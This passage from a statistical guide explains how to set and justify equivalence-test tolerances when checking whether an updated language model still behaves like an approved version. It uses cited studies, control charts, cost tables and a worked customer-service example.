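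They add two checks that a tester can make before collecting new data. The first is the precision floor, which is 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. An independent simulation cannot pass with a tolerance below this floor, however accurate it is. In one experiment on group discussions, an AI facilitator led groups of people to mention 2.9 more facts, with a standard error of 0.81. The floor was therefore 1.33 facts, almost half the effect.

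The other check is whether an obviously inadequate model would pass, which would show that the tolerance is too loose. Shao and colleagues use a prediction of zero effect, which ignores the experiment. They compared it with GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments, using a tolerance of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, but the prediction of zero also passed on 42 of those. On these 42, a pass is no evidence that GPT-4 predicted any response to the experiment.

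The customer-service developer can apply the same idea to the copy of the spring model that gives the wrong refund period in one out of ten answers. That copy's distance was no larger than the noise floor, so it would pass any tolerance that an unchanged model can pass. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on the refund error rate. For example, if the autumn model makes no errors in 150 independent refund answers, the developer can rule out an error rate of 2% or more at the 5% significance level.

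### Other sources of a threshold

Some researchers justify a tolerance by comparing it with a larger difference. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert answers. The researchers converted the ratings to a percentage deviation, where lower is better. Eight models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%, and the other two scored 47.0% and 49.4%. The researchers justified a tolerance of 5 percentage points by the gap between the two groups, which they reported as 30 to 48 points across subjects. All 28 pairs among the eight models counted as equivalent at this tolerance, and 24 did at a tolerance of 3 points.

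The 5-point tolerance is easy to understand, but its justification is weak. A difference isn't harmless just because it is small compared with another one. In the study's results, the gap is also only 19 points for specialist knowledge. The paper describes the tolerance as pre-specified, which is hard to reconcile with basing it on those results.

The reported verdicts also don't follow from the test that Aledhari and colleagues describe, which treats the two models' scores as unpaired. Llama and DeepSeek differ by 2.9 points, and their reported intervals imply a standard error of about 2.2 points for that difference. The 90% interval would then run from about −0.8 to 6.6 points, which extends past 5. A test that paired the scores question by question could give a much narrower interval, because the eight models did well and badly on the same questions. Readers need to know which test produced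 the verdicts.

Past variation is another common source. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt a method that factories have long used to monitor production. The tester records a measurement repeatedly while the system is behaving normally, computes the average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the readings, and raises an alarm when a new reading falls outside

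$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma$$

where *k* is often 3. If weekly distances from the approved answers average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the upper limit is 0.09. With independent, normally distributed readings and *k* = 3, about one reading in 740 would exceed the upper limit by chance, or roughly 12 a year for an hourly check.

Helm and colleagues compare fixed limits, calculated once from an initial period, with adaptive limits, recalculated from the most recent readings. They simulated five agents that exchanged information about a changing environment. Fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned, and adaptive limits mostly did not. However, adaptive limits can miss a harmful change that happens slowly enough, because they adjust to it. Fixed limits are the better choice for the customer-service developer, who wants to know whether the model still behaves like the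 version approved in spring.

Control limits identify readings that are unusual for a particular system, whether or not they reflect a change that matters. A trivial change to a very stable model would trigger an alarm, and a very erratic model could get much worse without triggering one. The limits are best used to decide when to investigate.

A developer who has records of earlier updates can base the tolerance on costs. Suppose the developer has measured 25 past updates and knows from customer complaints and manual checks that 20 were harmless and 5 harmful. Investigating an update costs $200, and failing to notice a harmful one costs $5,000. In this invented example, the possible tolerances compare as follows:

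| Tolerance | Harmless updates flagged | Harmful updates missed | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 0 | $2,400 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0 | $600 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 2 | $10,200 |

A tolerance of 0.10 is the cheapest. Harmful updates may be rarer in practice than in the records, so the developer should also weight the two kinds of error by how often harmful and harmless updates occur. If one update in fifty is harmful, the expected cost per update is about $118, $29 and $50 for the three tolerances, so 0.10 is still the cheapest.

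This method connects the tolerance directly to consequences, but it needs enough labelled updates. A tolerance that misses none of five harmful updates could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%. The developer should revise the tolerance as more labelled updates accumulate, and apply the new value only to later updates.

### When no tolerance can be defended

Sometimes nobody knows how much difference would matter. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight language models could tell when someone had altered their internal computation. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Ferrara did not choose a tolerance, and instead reported the smallest one that an equivalence test would have passed:

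$$|\text{estimate}-0.5|+1.645\times\text{standard error}$$

The result was 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. Readers who consider an advantage of one point important can conclude that the models showed none that large, but the data do not settle the question for those who care about a tenth of a point.

For a distance between models, the figure to compare with the tolerance is the upper end of the 90% interval. If the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08, the data support equivalence for any tolerance above 0.08. A tester shouldn't then set the tolerance at 0.081 and report that the models passed, because every comparison passes a tolerance chosen this way.

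The bound also applies only to the quantity measured. For example, in one of the eight models, the yes-or-no reports contained no information about the alterations, but the confidence attached to them distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.647.

Reporting the verdict at several tolerances shows how much it depends on the choice, even when the chosen tolerance is reasonable. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, studied support for affordable housing. In a survey of 843 Americans, support fell when a proposed development was closer to home, and it fell by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. When Qwen 2.5 14B played the respondents, this owner-renter difference was 0.242. The 90% interval for the difference between model and humans was −0.058 to 0.139. The model therefore passed at the chosen tolerance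 of 0.20 and would also pass at 0.15, but would fail at 0.10.

The tolerance of 0.20 was strict enough to exclude a model that showed no gap, since the human gap was 0.285. But the model passed overall despite large errors within political groups. Among Republicans, the gap was 0.335 for humans and only 0.044 for the model, while among Independents it was 0.326 for humans and 0.500 for the model. These errors partly cancelled in the average. Cai and colleagues conclude that a model can match an overall effect without representing the population behind it. Errors can also cancel across questions, so the developer should set a tolerance for each important group of questions as well as for the full set.

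If the developer tests several groups and will approve the update only when every group passes an equivalence test, each test can stay at the 5% level. If an alarm in any one group counts as a change, ten groups give ten chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to test each of the ten groups at the 0.5% level.

### Three verdicts

With a tolerance of 0.10, the developer can use one interval for both tests. The interval has to allow for noise, and the developer can calculate it as follows:

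1. For each question, take the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings and subtract the noise, which is the sum of the models' answer variances divided by the number of answers.
2. Average the results over the questions, keeping any negative ones.
3. Divide the standard deviation across the questions by the square root of the number of questions, which gives the standard error.
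4. Go 1.645 standard errors down and up from the average, and take the square root of each end, using zero if the lower end is negative.

The verdict is "changed" if the whole interval is above the tolerance, "equivalent" if the whole interval is below it, and "undecided" if the tolerance lies inside the interval.

Models A and B in the running example differ by 0.5 on one question in twelve and agree on the rest, which puts them 0.144 apart. Suppose the developer collects 40 answers per question, and each model's answers have a variance of 0.08 as before. Model E is new, and differs from A by only 0.2 on one question in twelve. With samples that contain exactly these proportions, typical results would be:

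| Models | Questions | Average squared distance | Standard error | 90% interval for the distance | Verdict at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 240 | 0.0208 | 0.0045 | 0.12 to 0.17 | Changed |
| A and E | 48 | 0.0033 | 0.0019 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Equivalent |
| A and B | 48 | 0.0208 | 0.0102 | 0.06 to 0.19 | Undecided |

The top and bottom rows describe the same two models. Only four of the 48 questions show the difference, and another sample of 48 might easily contain two or seven. About 96% of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so collecting more answers to the same 48 would hardly reduce it. Because so few questions show the difference, the normal approximation behind the interval is also rough, and the developer should check it by resampling the questions.

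In other cases, a test with too few answers per question can fail to find identical models "equivalent". With 48 questions and four answers to each, two identical models would pass at a tolerance of 0.10 only about half the time, while with forty answers to each they would almost always pass. The developer can work this out from the spring answers before the update arrives, and so avoid running a test that even an unchanged model would often fail.

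The verdicts also depend on the tolerance:

| Interval | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 | Tolerance 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.17 | Changed | Changed | Equivalent |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Undecided | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 0.06 to 0.19 | Changed | Undecided | Equivalent |

With a tolerance of 0.20, the verdict is "equivalent" for all three comparisons, including the one that is "changed" at 0.10. A developer who chose the tolerance after seeing the intervals could get almost any verdict, so the report should include the date of that choice.

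The developer still has to make the decision, whatever the verdict. "Changed" means that the distance is larger than the developer agreed to ignore, but the change may be an improvement. "Equivalent" describes the average over these questions, and model E still answers one in twelve differently. If that question is about refunds, the decision should rest on the separate check for refund errors. After "undecided", the developer can collect answers to more questions or read the answers that differ most. If the old model will be unavailable too soon for either, the developer has to use a rule set in advance, such as sending refund questions to a person until the evidence is clearer.

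### What a report must state

- The two models or services, the route of access, and the dates of the answers
- The system prompt, any retrieved documents, the sampling settings and the length limit
- The questions, their source, their number and any weights
- The number of answers per question, and whether they came from separate sessions
- The encoder or kernel and the exact formula, including any division by the number of questions and whether the score is squared
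- The noise floor and how the tester measured it
- The distance with its interval, what that interval allows for, and the distances on individual questions
- The distances of reference pairs measured in the same way
- The tolerance, the reason for it, and whether the tester fixed it before seeing the results
- The null hypothesis, the error rate, the verdict, and the verdict at stricter and looser tolerances
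- The results of separate checks for serious errors that the distance could miss
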